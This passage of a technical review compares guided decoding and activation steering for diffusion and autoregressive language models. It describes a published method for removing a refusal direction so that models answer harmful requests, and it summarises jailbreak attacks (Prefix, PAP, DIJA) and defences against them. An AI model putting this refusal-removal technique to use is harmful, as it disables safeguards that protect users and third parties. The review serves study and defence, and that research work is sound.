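
v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

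The program can then add the direction to an activation h or remove it:

add: h ← h + α × v

remove: h ← h − (h · v) × v

Here α is the steering strength, and h · v measures how far h extends along v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along v. Subtracting 2v removes that component and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

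### Removing refusals

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) removed a refusal direction from hidden activations to stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They adapted the method from Arditi and colleagues, who had found a similar direction in autoregressive models.

They took 128 harmful prompts, dropped any that the model did not refuse, and added 128 harmless ones. They ran the model once on each prompt, without generating an answer, and recorded its activations at the template markers that chat software places before and after the user's message. Each combination of layer and marker gave one candidate direction, and they used 32 more harmful prompts to pick the most effective one. During generation, they removed this single direction at every layer, position and denoising step.

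The table shows results on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A phrase list detected refusals, and Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. MMaDA is a diffusion model that handles images as well as text.

| Method | LLaDA, refused | LLaDA, rated safe | MMaDA, refused | MMaDA, rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97% | 99% | 26% | 50% |
| Answer starts with "Sure, here is" | 0% | 57% | 0% | 29% |
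| Direction from a marker before the prompt | 4% | 19% | 12% | 25% |
| Direction from a marker after the prompt | 0% | 16% | 16% | 31% |

On LLaDA, removing the direction suppressed stock apologies and made more of the answers unsafe. Forcing the answer to begin "Sure, here is" also eliminated refusals, but most of those answers remained safe. On MMaDA, which refused far less to begin with, steering worked about as well as forcing that opening.

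In a masked diffusion model, the activations at the markers before the prompt depend on the request that follows. These markers would be useless in an autoregressive model, where each token can depend only on the tokens to its left, because their activations would be the same whatever the user asks.

Shnaidman and colleagues then restricted the intervention on LLaDA to find out where it works. Most of the effect came from the first denoising step, and steering only the late steps had little effect. Steering only the first block of text worked about as well as steering every block. Changing only the activations of the prompt tokens caused most of the drop in safety, while changing only those of the answer tokens had almost no effect. Steering only layers 9 to 24, out of 32, produced most of the effect.

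The direction carried over between languages. Without steering, at least 99% of answers were rated safe in both languages. Steering with a direction found from English prompts lowered this to 31% for Chinese prompts, and steering with one found from Chinese prompts lowered it to 9% for English prompts. LLaDA's direction had no effect on Llama 3, an autoregressive model. Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to masked diffusion models. But two separately trained models usually encode the same concept along different directions, so this failure may have little to do with diffusion. Testing whether a direction transfers between two unrelated diffusion models would help settle the question.

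They did not measure fluency or perplexity, and the printed samples raise doubts about quality. When asked how to steal hospital records, the steered LLaDA 1.5 gave instructions for hiding a fire alarm. A safety judge can mark such an answer as unsafe even though it doesn't help the person who asked.

### Borrowing activations from a reference text

In Avrahami and Nachmani's method, ILRR, an operator supplies a reference text with the wanted attribute, and the program moves the draft's activations towards those of the reference. The method needs no contrasting sets.

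At each step, the program masks the reference to the same degree as the current draft, so that the two are comparable, and runs the model on both. At selected layers it then applies

h ← h + α × (A(reference) − A(draft))

where A averages the activations over a window of about six neighbouring tokens. With α = 1, each token keeps its difference from the draft's local average, but the average itself now comes from the reference. Averaging is meant to transfer tone and subject without the exact wording. With very small windows, the output copied more phrases from the reference and its perplexity rose.

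Avrahami and Nachmani steered continuations of the 15 neutral openings towards toxicity and towards positive sentiment. As in the experiments on selection among drafts, a higher toxicity rate means the method is better at producing toxic text. All figures are for 50-token continuations, and the Feynman-Kac row shows the better of two settings on MDLM.

| Method | Toxic, MDLM | Positive, MDLM | Toxic, LLaDA | Positive, LLaDA |
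|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.9% | 36.7% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 3.8% | 37.4% | 9.0% | 69.4% |
| PG-DLM | 1.4% | 23.8% | 8.3% | 66.6% |
| ILRR, weakest setting | 4.7% | 43.4% | 45.4% | 97.7% |
| ILRR, strongest setting | 15.9% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 100.0% |

ILRR's lead on LLaDA is very large, and it used half the computation of the other methods. On MDLM, all the methods used equal computation. The selection methods had a harder task, however, because they relied on the model producing toxic text by chance, whereas ILRR received examples of it, with five references written for each opening. ILRR's output also repeats words from the references. One reference called someone "incompetent" and "clumsy", and the steered continuation used both words. A fairer baseline would have put the same reference in the prompt.

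Avrahami and Nachmani also used ILRR to steer LLaDA away from toxicity. On highly toxic openings, ILRR cut the share of toxic continuations from 40.9% to 8.0%, while best-of-four cut it to 13.2%. ILRR used a shared pool of 20 safe references and about half the computation of best-of-four. It uses no classifier during generation, so it cannot have reached this figure by searching for the grader's mistakes. Avrahami and Nachmani give no fluency figures for this test, so the effect on the quality of the text is unknown.

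Results depend heavily on the quality of the reference. In a test of positive sentiment, a normal reference gave 97.3% accuracy and a fluency score of 4.2 out of 5. Replacing half of its words at random lowered these to 69.3% and 2.6. A reference that repeated one idea still gave 84.0% accuracy, but fluency dropped to 2.1. Perplexity, where lower is normally better, fell from 18.3 to 3.5 even though the text was worse.

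Long answers need weaker steering. To steer a 512-token draft with a reference of about 60 tokens, the program stretches the steering signal across the draft and varies its strength in waves. On MDLM, changing from constant to varying strength lowered perplexity from 142.4 to 82.3, but also lowered the share of positive texts from 72.0% to 50.0%.

### Timing the intervention

Constant steering is also wasted on steps when the attribute is not forming. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured when attributes form in four models: MDLM, LLaDA, Dream and SEDD, a small model similar in size to MDLM.

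They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 12,000 to 16,000. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects or tones. For each attribute, they found the features that differed most between two sets of texts, such as sports and business news, and tracked how those features strengthened as the model wrote.

The timing of feature growth varied widely. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the denoising steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA's deepest measured layer, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of denoising, while topic and style developed more gradually. Dream's features hardly grew until the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its origin as an autoregressive model. A steering schedule that suits one model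 therefore may not suit another.

Their adaptive method divides the process into periods and sets the strength in each according to how much the attribute's features normally grow in it:

strength in a period = α × (growth in that period / growth in the busiest period)

If three periods account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the growth, their strengths are α, 0.5α and about 0.17α.

This should help under a simple model in which the damage in each period grows with the square of the steering strength, while the useful effect grows in proportion to the strength itself. In MDLM's deepest measured layer, 71% of topic growth occurs in the first of eight periods. If the other seven share the rest equally and steering works best where features grow most, constant steering does about four times as much damage as steering in proportion to that growth, for the same effect.

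The table compares constant and adaptive steering, with scores averaged over separate tests of sentiment, topic and style. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control, constant | Control, adaptive | Perplexity, constant | Perplexity, adaptive | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, constant | Fluency, adaptive |
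|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 86.3 | 59.7 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 83.8 | 48.9 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 35.2 | 5.5 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 35.8 | 20.8 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

Adaptive steering was clearly better on MDLM, where perplexity was much lower and control was almost equal. On SEDD and LLaDA, it also exerted less control, which by itself would improve text quality. It gave better quality in 82.2% of comparisons at equal control, but stronger control in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal quality.

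Steering one attribute on MDLM also shifted others, by up to 57 percentage points with constant steering and up to 33 with adaptive steering. An operator who steers against insults would want to check whether tone or subject also shifts. Zhou and colleagues did not test toxicity or refusals, so the right timing for a safety signal remains unmeasured.

### Steering only when the draft looks harmful

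Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, set the steering strength based on the current draft instead of using the same schedule for every request. They found that when LLaDA answered harmful prompts, signs of harm in its activations were weak at first and grew as it generated the first block.

The method uses two directions. A gating direction, which measures risk, comes from the difference between harmful and benign prompts. A steering direction, which changes the text, comes from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one a refusal and the other a harmful reply. The method masks both answers in the same places, at rates from 30% to 80%, and averages only the activations at the masked positions, so the steering direction reflects what the model is about to write.

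At each step, the program averages the activations of the committed tokens and measures how far this average extends along the gating direction. The resulting score determines the gate:

gate = (score − threshold) / width, limited to between 0 and 1

The program then adds the steering direction at the masked positions, with a strength proportional to the gate. LLaDA's threshold is 7.0. If the width were 2, a score of 6 would give no steering, 8 half strength, and 9 or more full strength.

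Steering can't change committed tokens, so Lee and colleagues added a repair stage. When the first block of 32 tokens is complete, a small detector uses the block's activations to estimate whether the answer is unsafe. If so, the program masks the block and 80% of the prompt, and the model fills in both again under steering. On LLaDA, generation with a single check took about 20% more computation than without the defence.

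The experiments used three attacks on requests from JailbreakBench: Prefix, which puts a long role-play instruction before the request; PAP, which rewrites the request persuasively; and DIJA, which surrounds masked positions with harmful text. Attack success rates are averages from two judge models. The last two columns give the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions and its accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems.

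| Model and defence | Prefix | PAP | DIJA | Harmless questions refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
| LLaDA, safety prompt | 63.7% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 80.4% |
| LLaDA, steering and remasking | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 13.8% | 73.0% |
| Dream, none | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| Dream, safety prompt | 0.0% | 11.8% | 35.5% | 51.9% | 33.2% |
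| Dream, steering and remasking | 0.2% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

On LLaDA, the defence almost eliminated successful Prefix attacks and cut DIJA's success rate by about a quarter. It made little difference to Dream's attack rates, though Dream refused fewer harmless questions. The two judge models gave very different results for Dream's answers under DIJA. Without the defence, Llama Guard 4 classified 64.3% of them as harmful and gpt-oss-20b only 7.3%. With the defence, the figures were 60.7% and 11.3%.

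Steering contributed only part of the gain on LLaDA. With remasking but no steering, DIJA succeeded 73.5% of the time, ten points more than with both. Without the detector, which triggers the remasking, DIJA succeeded 84.0% of the time, barely less than with no defence. Steering alone therefore seems too weak to overcome harmful text already in the draft. Masking most of the prompt also lets the model answer a different request, so some failed attacks may have produced irrelevant replies instead of refusals.

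LLaDA lost 9.5 points on GSM8K, whose problems are harmless, although Lee and colleagues describe general capability as preserved. An oversensitive detector may be responsible, since on LLaDA it triggers when the estimated probability of harm reaches 12%. Models with higher thresholds lost less. LLaDA 1.5 lost 4.0 points with a threshold of 25%, and Dream lost 2.2 with a threshold of about 39%.

### What steering needs, compared with a classifier

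Activation steering requires reading and changing the model's activations during a pass, which is possible with an open model but not through an ordinary commercial interface. Best-of-n needs only finished texts. Feynman-Kac steering needs control of the sampler but can leave the network unchanged.

A direction is also specific to one model, whereas a text classifier can score the output of any model, and a public one may need no new training data. But a direction takes little data and computation to find and apply. Shnaidman and colleagues used a few hundred prompts, and each removal takes only simple arithmetic. ILRR needs even fewer examples but doubles the number of model passes. Sparse autoencoders take much more preparation, because an operator must train them on each model's activations and then collect labelled texts for every attribute.

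A fixed direction also provides no way to tell whether the steering worked, so Lee and colleagues had to add a detector, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. It ranked a harmful draft above a benign one about 99% of the time, but it works only with the model that supplied its training data.

### When a prompt works better

Prompting requires neither access to the model's internals nor paired examples. Zhou and colleagues compared steering with short instructions such as "Write about sports:". Each cell below gives control, followed by fluency out of 5.

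| Task | Prompt | Mean-difference direction | Adaptive feature steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, positive sentiment | 80.9%, 3.33 | 91.0%, 3.56 | 85.4%, 3.52 |
| LLaDA, sports | 64.9%, 3.40 | 28.6%, 3.42 | 99.3%, 2.94 |
| LLaDA, informal style | 45.1%, 2.71 | 38.8%, 3.25 | 69.8%, 2.46 |
| Dream, positive sentiment | 80.3%, 3.50 | 98.0%, 3.63 | 99.5%, 3.67 |
| Dream, sports | 61.5%, 3.73 | 95.7%, 2.95 | 100.0%, 1.19 |
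| Dream, informal style | 20.6%, 3.48 | 92.8%, 2.31 | 97.0%, 1.76 |

The plain mean-difference direction did worse than the prompt on topic and style in LLaDA. Feature steering controlled every attribute better than the prompt did, but on Dream's sports task it reached 100% control while producing text that the judge rated close to gibberish. The prompt gave weaker control on that task but kept the writing fluent. Sentiment was the only attribute on which steering beat the prompt on both control and fluency in both models.

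The results on safety are also mixed. In An and Han's test of reducing toxicity, activation steering did slightly worse than a prompt. On Dream, attacks succeeded less often on average with the safety prompt (15.8%) than with Lee and colleagues' defence (17.3%), but the prompt made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions. On LLaDA, the same prompt nearly doubled the success of Prefix attacks.

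## Comparison with guided decoding in autoregressive models

The usual baselines for guided diffusion language models are PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, which date from 2019 to 2021. They are still useful for understanding how guided decoding works, but autoregressive models have since become far larger, and the methods for steering them have changed.

### Steering with a classifier: PPLM and FUDGE

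As an autoregressive model writes, it stores some of the activations it computed for earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 by adding a correction, ΔH, to these stored activations, H. Before each new token, a classifier estimates from the activations whether the text has the attribute, and the program updates the correction three to ten times:

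ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / |g|ᶜ

Here g is the gradient of log p(attribute | H + ΔH), |g| is its length, and α and c are constants. With c = 1, every update has length α, however large the gradient is. The update changes the model's internal record of the words already written, but not the words themselves, and this affects its next word. The classifier can have only about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

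PPLM's classifier judges the text so far. FUDGE's classifier predicts how the text will end. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, cut each training text into all its possible openings and gave every opening the label of the finished text. A classifier trained on these examples estimates p(attribute | opening), and Bayes' rule then gives

p(next token | opening, attribute) ∝ p(next token | opening) × p(attribute | opening + next token)

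To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable next tokens. Its classifier can favor words that make on-topic words more likely later. When Yang and Klein used FUDGE to generate text about space, it produced the phrase "mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on their list of space words, but the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was on the list.

### Reweighting with language models: GeDi, DExperts and reward-augmented decoding

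GeDi gets its classifier from a small language model that can generate text conditioned on either of two labels. Bayes' rule converts the model's two sets of predictions into a class probability for every possible next token at once. *GeDi* (2020) also trains this model directly as a classifier, because language models used this way tend to be less accurate than purpose-built classifiers.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

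guided logits = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

The logits z come from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α is the guidance strength. In terms of probabilities, the rule is

p(guided) ∝ p × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Suppose the main model gives "kind" 50%, "rude" 30% and "idiotic" 20%. The expert gives them 70%, 25% and 5%, and the anti-expert gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. At α = 2, the guided probabilities are 96.7%, 3.3% and 0.03%. Negative guidance in masked diffusion has the same form, but it prompts the main model to get the comparison instead of using an expert and an anti-expert.

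Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. They measured toxicity with the 2021 version of Perspective API and variety as the proportion of distinct three-word sequences.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
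|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Human raters noticed a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. The method needs little data, since expert models trained on about 650 comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose interface showed Liu and colleagues only the 100 most probable tokens.

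Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, replaced the two small models with one reward model. It gives each of the k most probable next tokens a score ρ between 0 and 1, and the method adds β × ρ to the token's logit. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can store its computations for the earlier text and process only the new token. For a 100-token text with 20 candidates per token, it processes 2,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. The method reduced toxicity more than any earlier guided decoding method and matched methods that retrain the model.

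Deng and Raffel also calculated how much computation each method needs relative to the unguided model:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The steering models stay small as the main model grows, so for three of the four methods the relative computational overhead nearly disappears. Speed comparisons based on GPT-2 therefore greatly overstate how much guided decoding would slow a current model. A small classifier would also add little computation to a large diffusion model. But classifier-free guidance doubles the number of model passes at any model size, and selecting among eight drafts requires eight times as many passes as generating one.

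### Guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Newer guided decoding methods, mostly called "inference-time alignment", usually steer towards a reward model's score for helpfulness or safety instead of a toxicity score. Most reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes GenARM, which trains a reward model to score individual tokens.

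Other methods extend FUDGE's idea of predicting the outcome. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) ranks candidate tokens with a value function, an estimate of the reward that the finished text will earn. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a value function to avoid altering answers that would have been safe anyway. Their program removes every candidate token for which the estimated chance of a safe ending is below a threshold c, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If the estimates are exact, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

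c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where p is the unguided model's chance of answering a prompt safely. With c = 0.3 and p = 90% for every prompt, the limit is 4.8%. If p is only 50%, it rises to 43%, so the guarantee says much less about hostile prompts. Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe answers. They report a better balance of safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model than earlier methods achieved. The Safety-Aware Denoiser has no such limit on needless changes, and it raised LLaDA's perplexity on harmless openings by 71%.

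Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, addressed the choice of guidance strength. They score each answer by

helpfulness − λ × harm

and use a small set of prompts to find the λ that keeps average harm within a chosen budget. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and another scores 4 and 0. The first wins at λ = 0.3 and the second at λ = 1. Average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the right value. The budget applies to the average, so individual answers can still exceed it.

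Best-of-n performed best among the decoding methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested with this score, and it came close to fine-tuning. Best-of-eight also left fewer unsafe outputs than the Safety-Aware Denoiser in Yusuf and colleagues' larger test on LLaDA and Dream. A guidance method in either family of models therefore has to beat generating several answers and picking one.

Recent work on autoregressive models has also returned to using gradients. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that sampling methods can only choose among answers the base model is able to produce. It uses a reward model's gradient to insert a few "nudging" tokens into the output.

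### Judging the whole draft

A classifier that guides a diffusion language model can score every position at once, whereas one that guides an autoregressive model can score only the text generated so far. This seems a clear advantage for requirements on the whole text, and FUDGE failed badly on the syntax trees that Diffusion-LM handled well.

In principle, however, writing from left to right loses nothing. Suppose a reply begins "You should just" and has three possible endings:

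| Ending | Model's probability | Non-toxic score | After Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drop by" | 40% | 0.95 | 44.2% |
| "drop dead" | 10% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| "play dead" | 50% | 0.95 | 55.2% |

A perfect FUDGE classifier gives "drop" a score of 0.77, because four in five of its continuations are harmless, and gives "play" 0.95. The guided model then generates "drop" 44.8% of the time and, after "drop", generates "dead" 1.3% of the time. "Drop dead" therefore appears in 0.6% of replies, which is exactly the rate given by Bayes' rule. The model also avoids the accidental word pairs that masked models can produce when they fill two positions together, because it generates one word at a time.

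This exactness holds only at a guidance strength of 1. At higher strengths, guidance only approximates its target, as it does in masked diffusion.

Both diffusion guidance and autoregressive guided decoding require a classifier to judge unfinished text. A diffusion draft covers the full length, but early on it is mostly noise or masks, which made early guidance unreliable in SSD-LM and STAR-LDM. An autoregressive model gives the classifier only the opening, though all of it is real text. Diffusion should work better when the end of a text constrains its beginning, as in a syntax tree. But an insult often lies in a few neighbouring words, which a left-to-right classifier can judge as soon as they become likely.

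### Repairing early mistakes

*Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* argues that changing an autoregressive model's logits causes errors that spread through the rest of the text, while a diffusion model can correct small errors in later steps. This is true of diffusion models that can revise their tokens, and the results with ReMDM suggest that this ability matters. But a standard masked sampler can't change a token once it is committed, so it has no such advantage over an autoregressive model.

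Autoregressive systems have other ways to deal with a bad start, including activation steering. A value function can steer the model away from a word that usually leads to unsafe output, and best-of-n sampling can discard the whole answer. A second model can also rewrite the finished answer, changing words anywhere in it. Rewriting requires a second round of generation, whereas a diffusion model that can revise its tokens makes repairs during the first.

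Even simple filtering was a strong baseline. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) let an autoregressive model with 1.4 billion parameters make up to four attempts at each continuation. They kept the first one that a classifier rated as clearly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. For toxic prompts, filtering reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations from 87% to 31%, while PPLM reduced it only to 76%.

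### Combining several controls

Controls can be combined by adding the gradients of several classifiers, which follows from Bayes' rule and does not depend on diffusion. For autoregressive models, FUDGE adds its classifiers' log-probabilities to the next-token logits, and PPLM can add the gradients of several attribute models.

Yang and Klein tested this by giving each model the first line of a rhyming couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and having it generate a second line with the right metre and rhyme that also ended a sentence. FUDGE, which used one classifier for each requirement, met all three 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM.

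Adding controls together works well only when they are roughly independent. If one classifier's gradient is +3 at some coordinate and another's is −2, the draft moves by +1, away from the second requirement. Diffusion-LM met each requirement less often when requirements were combined than when each was used alone, and the Cornell group did not measure DGLM's success with combined controls. There is therefore little evidence that controls combine better in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones.

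### Why guidance costs fluency

Strong guidance can favour garbled text because a classifier learns to separate two kinds of real text, and its scores mean little elsewhere. Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked steering quickly produces such "fooling examples". PPLM therefore penalises any divergence from the original model's predictions, and it samples from a blend of the two:

p(blend) ∝ p(steered)^0.9 × p(original)^0.1

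Suppose steering raises the probability of a nonsensical word from one in a million to 0.5. Before rescaling, the blended value is 0.13, which is about a quarter of the steered value but still far too high.

As a stricter safeguard, DExperts discards the main model's least probable tokens before adding the experts' logits, so steering cannot bring those tokens back. Reward-augmented decoding and value-filtered decoding also select only from the main model's candidates. SSD-LM gained a similar benefit by sampling only from the most probable tokens.

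In masked diffusion, this safeguard does not protect combinations of words. Suppose a reply has two masks, and the model's possible phrases are "Shut up" (90%), "Thank you" (5%) and "Well done" (5%). If the program fills both masks in one step, it writes a mixed pair such as "Shut you" 18.5% of the time. If strong guidance then eliminates "Shut" and "up", the two polite words left in each position are equally likely, and half of all replies are "Thank done" or "Well you". Guidance made the text less coherent because it replaced one dominant phrase with two alternatives, although every remaining word was plausible in its position.

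An autoregressive model would choose "Thank" first and then "you". Its weakness is that an odd early word becomes part of the context for every later word.

### How low perplexity can hide repetition

Repetition lowers perplexity because it makes text predictable. Suppose a passage repeats a ten-token phrase ten times. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 2% the first time and 90% every time after that, the passage has a perplexity of about 1.6, far below that of good prose. Steering DLM-SWAI too strongly produced this kind of repetitive text.

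The effect also appears without steering. With pure noise in place of a plan, DGLM produced text with lower perplexity than human text from the same source (17.3 against 19.2), but also lower diversity (45.9 against 58.4). The diversity score multiplies the proportions of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences.

High perplexity can be just as misleading. In Yang and Klein's test, Shakespeare's own second lines had an average perplexity of 333.8, compared with 44.3 for GPT-2's. A well-written, polite reply to a hostile opening may also have high perplexity under the reference model. A handful of very improbable texts can also raise the mean, as they did for GPT-2 on one of the Cornell group's datasets, where its mean perplexity was 116.3. A fair comparison therefore needs a measure of diversity, median as well as mean perplexity, and human ratings.

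### What confounds the published comparisons

Most of the direct comparisons use GPT-2 or models of similar size. Their results may not carry over to modern models, which write better and have usually had safety training. The instruction-tuned version of LLaDA refused 97% of Shnaidman and colleagues' harmful requests without guidance, which left little for guidance to improve. Training data can also affect toxicity, even without safety training. Welbl and colleagues' model was trained on web text filtered with a keyword list to remove vulgar pages. When generating 25 texts without a prompt, it had a 16% chance of producing at least one toxic text, compared with 33% for GPT-2.

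The steering classifiers also differ, as they did when Cardei and colleagues compared Constrained Discrete Diffusion with PPLM and FUDGE. Guidance strength can also decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 for DExperts after weighing toxicity against fluency. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that GeDi's default strength of 30 gave almost infinite perplexities on existing text, and used 0.3 for that test. If each method is run at only one strength, the comparison may reflect only how carefully each was tuned.

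Perspective API adds a further problem because Jigsaw has changed it repeatedly. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. For one recent detoxification method, the average maximum toxicity of the same texts fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months. On a public benchmark of 37 language models, rescoring moved one model up 12 places.

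The changes affect some methods more than others. In 2021, 52.0% of openings led to a toxic continuation with GPT-2 and 12.8% with DExperts, which is about three quarters lower. When the Cornell group rescored the published texts for 5,000 openings, the figures were 25.4% and 2.2%, a drop of about nine tenths. Part of the difference may come from the choice of openings, but any paper that compares new scores with old published ones risks a serious error. Deng and Raffel avoided this by rescoring their baselines too.

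Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with a known version. They also report that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a little over 100 tokens of English, so its scores don't reflect the rest of a long answer.

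Their review of 241 papers also criticises circular evaluation, in which the same tool labels a method's training data and grades its output. They cite DExperts as an example. Liu and colleagues actually trained its expert models on human-labelled comments, but these came from a Jigsaw competition, so the training data and the grader may still share some errors.

### Text by and about minority groups

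Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text as toxic when it mentions a minority group or uses African-American English. Steering a language model with these classifiers can make it worse at handling such text.

Xu and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 with tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. They also collected non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As they strengthened GeDi's steering, this ratio rose to almost 400.

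When the opening was in African-American English, crowdworkers also rated continuations from steered models lower on topic, fluency and style than those from unsteered models. Every method Xu and colleagues tested, including best-of-ten filtering, tended to change the subject. They blame the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate words for those groups with toxicity.

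Welbl and colleagues found that the problem gets worse as detoxification becomes more effective. After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the texts with high toxicity scores harmless. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". That model's ability to predict text also declined more for text about women and ethnic minorities, particularly Hispanic Americans, and for tweets in African-American English. These losses came from filtering the training data, whereas Xu and colleagues tested guided decoding directly.

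The standard metrics can miss this harm. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues showed that it can raise a model's loss on texts of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n per token

A filter that blocks 99% of texts about women and accepts everything else has ε = 0.01. On 100-token texts about women, the loss rises by at most 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%. A small change in perplexity is therefore not evidence that a filter treats groups equally.

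Guided diffusion language models could easily inherit these biases. The Cornell group's toxicity probe and the classifier in Constrained Discrete Diffusion were both trained on Jigsaw's comments. DLM-SWAI would penalise a group's name wherever it appears if the name is more common in the toxic collection. Reward models aren't a safe alternative. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on African-American text, often gave mainstream English higher scores, and steered conversations towards it.

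No one appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' test on a guided diffusion language model. The closest work is *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026), which describes fairness in these models as "largely uncharacterized". Saito and colleagues tested LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream on 10,000 questions designed to reveal stereotypes, using 24 combinations of sampler settings for each model. Every model's bias score varied by more than 40% across the settings, which included block length and the number of tokens filled per step. Training reduced the average bias but did not reliably remove this variation. They tested neither dialect nor toxicity guidance, but their findings suggest that a fairness result at one sampling speed may not hold at another.

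Steering can also reduce this kind of bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six autoregressive models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to continue African American English text in standard English. Activation steering along a dialect direction improved the match to the prompt's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative, with little loss of fluency in standard English. A similar correction might work in masked models, which also respond to activation steering.

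### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of diffusion. *Don't Let It Fade* used models of equal size, but its toxicity test had no prompts and left out DExperts and all later methods. A better test would compare a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same data. With equal training compute, the diffusion model would be weaker, since MDLM needs about 14 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. The test would therefore need two such pairs, one matched in compute and the other in quality.

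The classifiers for the two models cannot be identical, because one scores openings and the other scores masked drafts, but they should have the same design and training labels. Best-of-n would be a common baseline, because the same classifier can score finished text from both models. If, for the same total computation, guidance improves on best-of-n by more in the diffusion model, diffusion makes guidance more effective. If the improvement is equal, any remaining difference comes from the base models.

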